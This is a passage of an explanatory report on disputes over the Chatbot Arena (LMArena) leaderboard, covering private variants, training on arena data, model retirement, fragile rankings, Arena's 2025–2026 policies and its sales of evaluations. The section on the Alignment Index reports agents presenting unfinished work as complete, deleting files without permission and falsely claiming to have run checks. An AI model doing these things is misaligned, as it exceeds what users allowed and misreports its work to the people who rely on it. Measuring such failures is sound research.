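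The remaining difference could come from the dates covered or from how each side classified particular licenses. It is also unclear what LMArena counted. LMArena describes the figure as the share of battles "involving an open model". If open models filled 38.6% of places and the site paired models at random, about 62% of battles (1 − 0.614²) would include at least one open model. The two sides' figures therefore agree only if LMArena, like the paper, counted places rather than battles.

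Open models made up 51% of the models in the study, so even a share of about 40% was less than proportional. By Singh and colleagues' count, open models of both kinds had 46% of the places in the second quarter of 2024 but only 32% in the first quarter of 2025.

### Training on arena data

Receiving more prompts is an advantage only if they help a company build models that win more votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model from the same base model for the same number of steps. Chatbot Arena battles supplied none of the training examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, math, code and multilingual examples.

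They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult English prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
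| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If votes on the site had produced the same win rates, the version trained without arena data would have scored about 205 points below Llama, and the version with the most arena data about one point below. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the gain from 0% to 30% arena data is clearly too large to be explained by luck in the choice of prompts. The gain from 30% to 70% is less certain, especially because each version was trained only once.

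LMArena reasonably objected that a 112% gain on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, is not evidence of a gain on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen the benchmark because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from people's votes. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't show that a model that doubles its win rate on ArenaHard by training on similar prompts would gain as much with voters. The judge, GPT-4o, may also rate certain styles higher than people do. Putting the three versions on Chatbot Arena as private variants would have measured the gain with voters directly.

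The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they seem for Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains were specific to the arena. Training on conversations could make a model's explanations clearer without teaching it more chemistry or law, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. To distinguish overfitting from a general improvement in conversation, the study would have needed open-ended prompts from another source.

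It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the prompts, because models trained this way need answers to imitate as well as prompts. If the answers in the arena data came from stronger models, Cohere's model may have learned from those answers, whereas a company that receives visitors' prompts gets only its own model's replies to them.

The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that arena data can help a model a great deal on prompts like those in the arena. LMArena said it shared data with companies "to help them improve their models", which would make little sense if the data were useless. Singh, Nan and colleagues leave the 112% figure out of their conference slides but make a stronger claim there, that access to more data enables overfitting to the arena. Neither side has measured the effect of the data on actual votes.

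### How often visitors repeat a prompt

Chatbot Arena's stream of new questions was supposed to protect it from this kind of preparation. Singh and colleagues checked how new the questions were by examining 197,217 prompts that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month reduced the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

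Arena's own *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, had similarly found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Many of the repeats were greetings or well-known trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Visitors tended to ask these when a new model came out. Others came from people who gave the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. The two studies used different tests of similarity, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

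Some of these repeats have little effect on the ranking. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) says the organizers began filtering overused prompts because so many newcomers typed "hello". Greetings made up 2.1% of the prompts in the later analysis. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that about 9% of the prompts in battles between Llama 3 and other top models were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama 3's win rate by less than 0.6 percentage points against four of its five rivals, and by 1.4 against the fifth, for which there were few votes. This shows that the repeats did not favor Llama 3, but it does not rule out a gain for a model trained on them.

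To estimate roughly how much a company might gain from knowing some prompts in advance, suppose 9% of next month's prompts have appeared before and its model would normally win half its battles. If preparation raises the model's chance of winning on repeated prompts from 50% to 60%, its overall win rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, worth about 6 points of Arena score. If it won every battle on a repeated prompt, it would gain about 31 points. Repeats alone are therefore unlikely to explain the large gain on ArenaHard. Knowing the kinds of questions visitors ask and the kinds of answers they like is probably more useful than knowing the exact questions.

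Recent data is also more useful than old data because the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A company that received thousands of prompts a week could notice such a change early and train its next model for it.

### Models that stopped appearing

Deprecation is the removal of a model from battles. Some removal is unavoidable, because companies switch off old models and the site has too few votes to keep testing hundreds of them. The December 2024 policy allowed the site to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered better ones at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues pointed out that outsiders could not check how the site applied this rule, because it did not specify whether a model had to meet both conditions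 or which prices counted.

The site's code listed 47 models as deprecated, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", meaning that the site had cut their sampling rates to almost zero without announcing it.

The paper's own percentages suggest somewhat fewer than 205 silent deprecations. Its appendix puts the silently deprecated models at 86.6% of the open-weight group and 87.8% of the fully open-source group, or about 107 models in all. The paper also states that open models account for 64% of all silent deprecations, which implies a total of about 167. If the total were 205, their share would be only 52%. The 205 therefore probably includes models that were on the official list. Even about 167 unannounced removals would be more than three times the 47 that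 the site had listed.

Open models were moderately more likely to be inactive than proprietary ones (88% to 89%, compared with about 80%). A proprietary model was therefore nearly twice as likely to still be in regular use. The policy of favoring new and highly ranked models could produce this gap even if nobody intended to favor companies over open developers. Private variants also counted as new models, which increased the competition for battles.

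Singh and colleagues proposed that the site instead retire the bottom 30% of each group once the scores had settled. This would treat the groups equally, but the site would sometimes show visitors a weak open model when it could have shown a better proprietary one. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the number of inactive models. It promised to explain more clearly how it retired models and to mark the retired ones. Arena's current policy refers to a public list of retired models.

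### What happens when the questions change

Removing a model can also affect the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry calculation uses shared opponents to compare models that were never paired, which works only if results from different times are comparable. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to show what can go wrong when the results are not comparable.

They invented four models, A to D, and two types of task. In the first 1,000 battles, most prompts were of the first type, and in the next 1,000 most were of the second. Model D was weak at the first task but much better at the second, except against A:

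| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A beats D | 60% | 80% |
| B beats D | 90% | 20% |
| C beats D | 70% | 10% |

In one run, all four models took part throughout. In the second, the site removed D halfway through, before the results could reflect its strength. A and D ranked lower in the second run than in the first, and B and C ranked higher.

The paper's win rates show why. Suppose that every available pair meets equally often and the prompts switch completely from one task to the other halfway through. If D stays, the ranking is A, B, D, C. If D is removed at the halfway point, the ranking is B, A, C, D. D falls to last place because only its bad results count. B and C benefit because they no longer face D when it would have beaten them, while A misses matches against D that it would have won even more often than before.

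Singh and colleagues treated the ranking with all four models as the true one, but that ranking also mixes old and new tasks. On the second task alone, D would come second, behind only A. The full ranking would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know which model was best for current questions, even if the site never removed a model. To serve that reader, the site could give recent votes more weight, but it would need to keep testing the older models.

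The simulation uses a very large invented reversal, in which B goes from about 380 points ahead of D to about 240 behind. Real prompts also change, and Arena (2025) reports a substantial increase in difficult prompts and coding. But such changes affect only part of the mix, and a model that is good at one kind of prompt is often good at others. The simulation shows that removals can change the order of the remaining models under these conditions. To measure how much they changed the real ranking, researchers would need to bring back some retired models, collect new votes and compare the scores.

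### What happens when too few models meet

The other simulation tested what happens when some pairs of models are never compared. Singh and colleagues gave seven models true scores from 1,000 to 1,450 and simulated 2,000 battles. The calculated ranking matched the true one when any two models could be paired, but four of the seven models were ranked incorrectly when only certain pairs were allowed.

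A leaderboard can't rank two groups of models against each other without battles between them, and if there are only a few, the comparison is imprecise. Suppose the only link between the groups is 100 votes on one pair of evenly matched models. The estimated gap between those two models has a standard error of about 35 points, and that error carries over to every comparison between the groups, even if each group has thousands of votes of its own.

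More votes on the linking pair would reduce this error. The site could keep a few old models in regular use as common opponents for models from different periods, and would not need to bring back the rest.

Singh and colleagues argued that removals could break up the real table of battles in this way, but the simulation doesn't show that this happened. They chose which pairs could meet in the simulation, whereas on the site most models face many opponents before they retire, and some of those opponents later face newer models. Analysts could use the battle records to check whether enough of these links remain. They could list which models had met and how often, then test how much the ranking depended on the weakest links.

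### How few votes decide first place

The top models can be nearly tied even when battles connect the models on a leaderboard well. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a published Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the leader.

Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove just 57 votes from this dataset, according to the MIT News article *Study*. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This method may miss some fragile rankings, but the recalculation confirms any change it finds.

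In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these defeats moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Such unexpected results have a large effect because a vote changes the scores in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win moves its score by 0.05 units and a loss by 0.95, or 19 times as much.

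Two votes among thousands can change a model's score by only about a point, so the leaders were already practically tied. Letting models share a rank should deal with such ties, but removing 29 votes, about 0.05% of the total, still changed which models shared first place.

These are worst cases, in which someone removes exactly the votes that most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97. Basketball rankings can be sensitive too. Removing 17 games from a record of 109,892 was enough to change the top team.

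The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller collection of judgments on 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the better questions may explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is more stable when the leader is further ahead.

Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, told MIT News that some of the influential voters might have clicked the wrong answer or not paid attention. She and her colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that guesses count for less. Close scores at the top also make a ranking more vulnerable to dishonest votes.

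Close comparisons need the most votes, so the near-tie among top models is a better reason to show them more often than visitors' enjoyment is. The extra battles would still send more prompts to the companies that make those models. Publishing the prompts quickly would reduce that advantage without making the ranking less precise.

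## 2025–2026: what Arena changed and how it came to sell evaluations

"The Leaderboard Illusion" made five recommendations. The table compares them with the mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), and the policy Arena had in force by autumn 2026.

| Recommendation | Mid-2025 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
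| Publish every variant's score | No, results stay private | No change | No change |
| Limit private variants per company | No limit except the site's capacity | No change | No change |
| Retire open and proprietary models equally | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |
| Use active sampling | No rule on sampling | Roughly equal rates, with extra battles for new and leading models | Roughly equal rates, with adjustments for "integrity" and user experience |
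| List removed models | Yes, from June 15, 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Arena fully adopted only the last recommendation. Outsiders can now look up which models Arena has retired, whereas Singh and colleagues had to infer this from battle records. Arena can still retire a model because a newer one exists or because another is both better and cheaper, and neither 2026 policy requires it to balance removals between open and proprietary models.

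Sampling public models at roughly equal rates would address much of the complaint about sampling, but the exceptions matter. In April, Arena cited extra battles for new and leading models as one example. The autumn policy omits that example, so readers know less about when Arena departs from equal rates.

### Private tests after the dispute

Arena still lets a company test several unreleased variants under code names, withdraw any of them, and privately see the scores of those that receive at least 1,000 votes. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Companies can therefore still disclose results selectively, but only before release.

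Since September 18, 2025, the leaderboard has marked a model's score "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously first. The label stays until the model has received "enough fresh votes" after release, but the policy doesn't specify how many. The label also doesn't show how many variants the company tested. The label that LMArena had planned in April 2025 would have covered fewer models but had a fixed end point.

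Arena could remove the luck of selection by discarding all votes cast before a model's release. It has recalculated scores from recent votes at least once. In July 2026, according to Arena's changelog, it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from July 1 onward.

Other rules would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 affair. A company can have a model ranked before its general release only if visitors can already use it on Arena and the company publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. The company must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. The April policy let a company choose the system prompt for its public model, the standing instructions that shape every answer. It could have used them to make the model chattier on Arena than elsewhere.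 The autumn policy no longer includes this option.

The rules on data have become looser. In 2025, LMArena shared with a company up to 20% of the votes from its private test. Neither 2026 policy mentions a cap. LMArena had also promised to publish, from July 1, 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, including which models were compared and which one won. The 2026 policies promise only "a fraction" of the data, but still state that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use partial data to check the method. For example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides a few lines of code that compute a ranking from a public dataset. But outsiders can't recompute the current ranking from a fraction of the votes.

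Arena also limits how much of its traffic private tests can take up. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and account for up to 40% of all model appearances. If Arena had 100 public models and 20 private variants and used the full allowance, each private variant would appear an average of four times per 100 battles, and each public model 1.2 times. The rule sets only a maximum, so the actual private share could be lower.

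### What reweighting can correct

Arena says its scores are unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets, because it reweights the votes when it calculates them. Chiang and colleagues had proposed such a correction in 2024. In July 2025, LMArena introduced what it called an improved version, which gives a battle less weight the more often battles like it occur.

If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, unequal sampling would not bias the scores, even without weights. But a language model may do better against some opponents than its score predicts, and its score then depends on how often it faces each one. Suppose models B and C both have 1,200 points, and A wins 70% of its votes against B but only 50% against C. If A faces both equally often, it wins 60% overall and gets about 1,270 points. If it faces B three times as often as C, it wins 65% and gets about 1,308. Reweighting counts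 each vote between A and B one third as much, which brings A back to 1,270.

The correction makes scores less precise. In the example, 1,000 votes give about the same precision as 720 votes split evenly between the two opponents, because the result now depends heavily on the 250 votes from battles with C. LMArena reported wider margins of error and more ties after the change, especially on leaderboards with few votes.

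Reweighting can't help if A and C have never been compared, because there are no votes to reweight. If they have been compared only ten times, it amplifies the random error in those ten votes. It also can't update old results. LMArena introduced the new weights partly because retired models stop collecting votes, but a retired model's battles still use the prompts that visitors wrote at the time.

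It also doesn't undo the effect of best-of-*N* selection, because the luckiest variant did win its votes. Companies whose models appear more often still receive more prompts. Arena's claim is reasonable for bias from unequal pairing, as long as every pair has enough votes, but it doesn't answer the main objections of 2025.

### Cleaning the votes and adding new ones

In July 2025, LMArena also changed which votes it counted. It limited the number of votes kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. This should reduce the benefit of preparing a model for greetings and well-known trick questions, although the method looks for identical prompts and may miss reworded ones. LMArena also began using a language model to find conversations in which the visitor tried to learn which model was answering, and discarded the votes from them, which made up less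 than 4% of the total. In September it added a filter for people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

In January 2026 Arena applied its filters more consistently to all votes, and it reports that the rankings hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the rankings don't depend much on exactly how the votes are filtered.

Arena made a larger change on May 12, 2026, when it began counting votes from battles that start in direct chat, where a visitor talks to one model instead of comparing two. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. The added votes make scores more precise, but they also change what the leaderboard measures. These battles start in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. A model that is good at such work could rise in the ranking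 without having changed.

These are the votes in which Arena found the two biases mentioned earlier, toward the answer on the left and toward the company whose model had already answered. It corrected for them as it does for style, with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the general technique. For a battle in a direct chat, one way to write the corrected formula is

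P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *g*₁ + *g*₂*d*))

where A is the model on the left and *s* is a model's strength. The coefficient *g*₁ measures the advantage of being on the left, and *g*₂ the advantage of coming from the same company as the earlier answers. The value of *d* is 1 if only A has this advantage, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise.

Voters' preference for the answer on the left is fairly harmless. If they chose it 54% of the time between equal models, the left position would be worth about 28 points, but each model gets that position about half the time if the site assigns positions at random.

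The preference for the same company doesn't cancel out, because some companies' models are more popular in direct chat. Suppose this preference adds 20 points, and company X's models gave the earlier answers in 30% of the sessions while company Y's gave them in 3%. Without a correction, X's models would gain about six points on average in these battles and Y's less than one.

The correction may sometimes remove too much. A model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier answers may continue the conversation better because it uses the same format and makes the same assumptions. If so, part of its advantage is a real benefit to the user, which the formula can't distinguish from mere familiarity.

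### From votes to agents at work

In the summer of 2026, Arena introduced several rankings that don't rely only on votes between two answers. A leaderboard launched on July 14 also takes factual accuracy into account, in response to the complaint that voters reward confident mistakes. On July 30 Arena added AutoEval, which uses programs trained on millions of votes to predict how people would rate a new model. Arena uses these predictions while it waits for real votes, which can save time, but a program trained on votes will tend to rate long or friendly answers highly, as voters do.

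The agent leaderboard, launched on June 4, was a bigger change. Visitors give an agent a task, such as fixing a program or researching a topic, and work with it for as long as they like. The site randomly assigns one model to lead each session and doesn't reveal which one. According to Arena (2026), people gave agents 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch, and the largest category was writing code.

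Random assignment is the main strength of this design. If people chose their own model, they might give the hardest jobs to the best one and make it look worse. When chance decides, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. Arena calls its method causal tracing. For each signal, such as whether the user approved the result, it estimates

effect of a model = its average result − the average result of all models

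Arena weights sessions to correct for unequal sampling, and it gives recent sessions more weight so that the scores reflect how models perform on current tasks. The vote-based leaderboards would benefit from similar weighting if prompts keep changing.

A model's effect is measured against the average, so it can change even if the model's own success rate doesn't. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a fourth model with a success rate of 80% raises the average from 60% to 65% and lowers the three effects to +5, −5 and −15.

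The first version averaged five signals with equal weight:

- confirmed success, based on the buttons with which users approve or reject a result;
- praise or complaint in the user's messages;
- steerability, whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- bash recovery, how quickly the agent recovered from its own error in bash, a text interface for running commands on a computer;
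- tool hallucination, whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

Within four months, Arena had found that two of these signals did not measure what they were supposed to. Steerability counted only turns that followed a correction. An agent that users corrected 20 times would score 80% if it fixed 16 of the mistakes, while one they corrected four times would score 75% if it fixed three. The first agent would score higher even though users had to correct it five times as often. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed the signal to include every turn it can judge, so an agent now gets credit for being right the first time.

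Bash recovery had a similar flaw, because it covered only sessions in which something went wrong. Its rules for detecting errors also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands had hidden. On October 12, Arena began using a language model to judge failures and counting them per command. It renamed the signal "bash reliability" and reported that many models' scores had shifted.

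By November 18, Arena had removed tool hallucination from the index, and confirmed success had become "task completion". Arena's (2026) help page from that date still gives the old explanation of steerability and both an old and a new definition of bash reliability. Arena also changed how it presents scores. In August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 (High) at 12.19% above average, while the coding index of November 22 uses scores such as 1,487.

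Arena openly explained the revisions to steerability and bash recovery and promised to publish recalculated scores. But people who chose a model from the earlier rankings relied partly on signals that underrated careful agents. Bean and colleagues' advice to define an ability precisely before testing it also applies to measures of real use.

The weights are also open to question. Bash reliability now makes up a quarter of the index, although agents ran bash in only 41.1% of sessions in the week that Arena described in June. In the November 22 coding index, Claude Fable 5.2's 158-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes from the three signals other than task completion, on which Sonnet scores slightly higher (1,346 to 1,338).

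Random assignment also has a small exception, because the site may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and break the session. This is convenient for the user, but it could make an unreliable model look better if the index ignored such sessions or credited the original model with its replacement's work.

### The Alignment Index

In its June post, Arena described a failure it called "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. If the user doesn't notice the omission and presses the approval button, the failure counts as a success.

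The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, looks for this kind of failure directly. It measures three things, which Arena's help page defines as follows:

- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that contradicts the evidence.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't.

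Arena (2026) compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), put Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, behind several OpenAI models. The article also described false attribution more broadly than the help page does, as crediting statements or facts to the wrong source.

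The index addresses a weakness of rankings based on satisfaction, because an agent can't improve its score just by pleasing the user. However, it is hard to rank models on rare failures. With an average of about 3,300 sessions per model, a 1% failure rate has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, so failure rates of 1% and 1.3% would be little more than one standard error apart. A failure must also be detected before it can lower the score, and the most successful deceptions are the hardest to detect.

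### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

When the dispute began in April 2025, the site had no commercial product. LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding the following month. In September it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with LMArena's users.

Arena's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's income over a full year, was $30 million in January 2026, when investors put $150 million into the company at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income was not recurring, because customers pay for what they use. On October 8 Arena announced another $200 million in funding, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures,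 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Some of the customers are companies whose models Arena ranks, and the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* sums up the objection. The fear is that Arena might favor a large customer, for example by showing its models more often or retiring them later. If it did, it could lose people's trust, without which its rankings have no value, and rival customers would object.

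Arena also has a less obvious conflict of interest over rules that apply to everyone. According to Sacra, a company that analyzes private businesses, AI developers can pay to test unreleased versions of their models on Arena's users. Arena therefore sells the private testing that Singh and colleagues wanted to limit. Customers pay by use, so a strict limit on variants could reduce Arena's income even if the limit applied equally to every company. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep allowing unlimited variants, although money doesn't explain why it first allowed them, because it had nothing to sell then.

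*Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, also by Sacra, warns that developers have a growing incentive to tune their models to the preferences of Arena's voters before release. A model tuned this way might rank high on Arena but do less well in a company's own software or customer service.

Arena's own research shows that votes can be valuable for this purpose. In October 2026, Arena reported training image generators on five million of its votes, combined with explicit quality criteria. One generator, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. This is more direct evidence than Cohere's 2025 experiment because people judged the results, whereas Cohere used a language model as the judge. However, it concerns images rather than text, and the quality criteria may have contributed to the gain.

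Arena also has its own product, Max, a router that passes each task to a suitable model. Arena says Max performs as well as the leading models on the agent leaderboard at 37% lower cost. Arena therefore uses its own measurements to advertise a service that competes for customers with the companies it ranks.

The founders reply that Arena has what they call structural neutrality. In its October funding announcement, which IT之家 quotes in Chinese, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and said it was taking on this role. Some features of the site support the claim. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, the site assigns tasks to agents at random, and anyone can inspect the ranking code. But these safeguards don't cover decisions made outside the ranking calculation, such as how many variants a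 customer may test.

None of this shows that paying companies rank higher than they should. To find out, researchers could compare models' results on Arena with their results on independent tests, and check whether Arena favors customers' models more than those of companies that don't pay. They would need to know who the customers are and how many variants each has tested, and Arena's policy doesn't require it to publish either.
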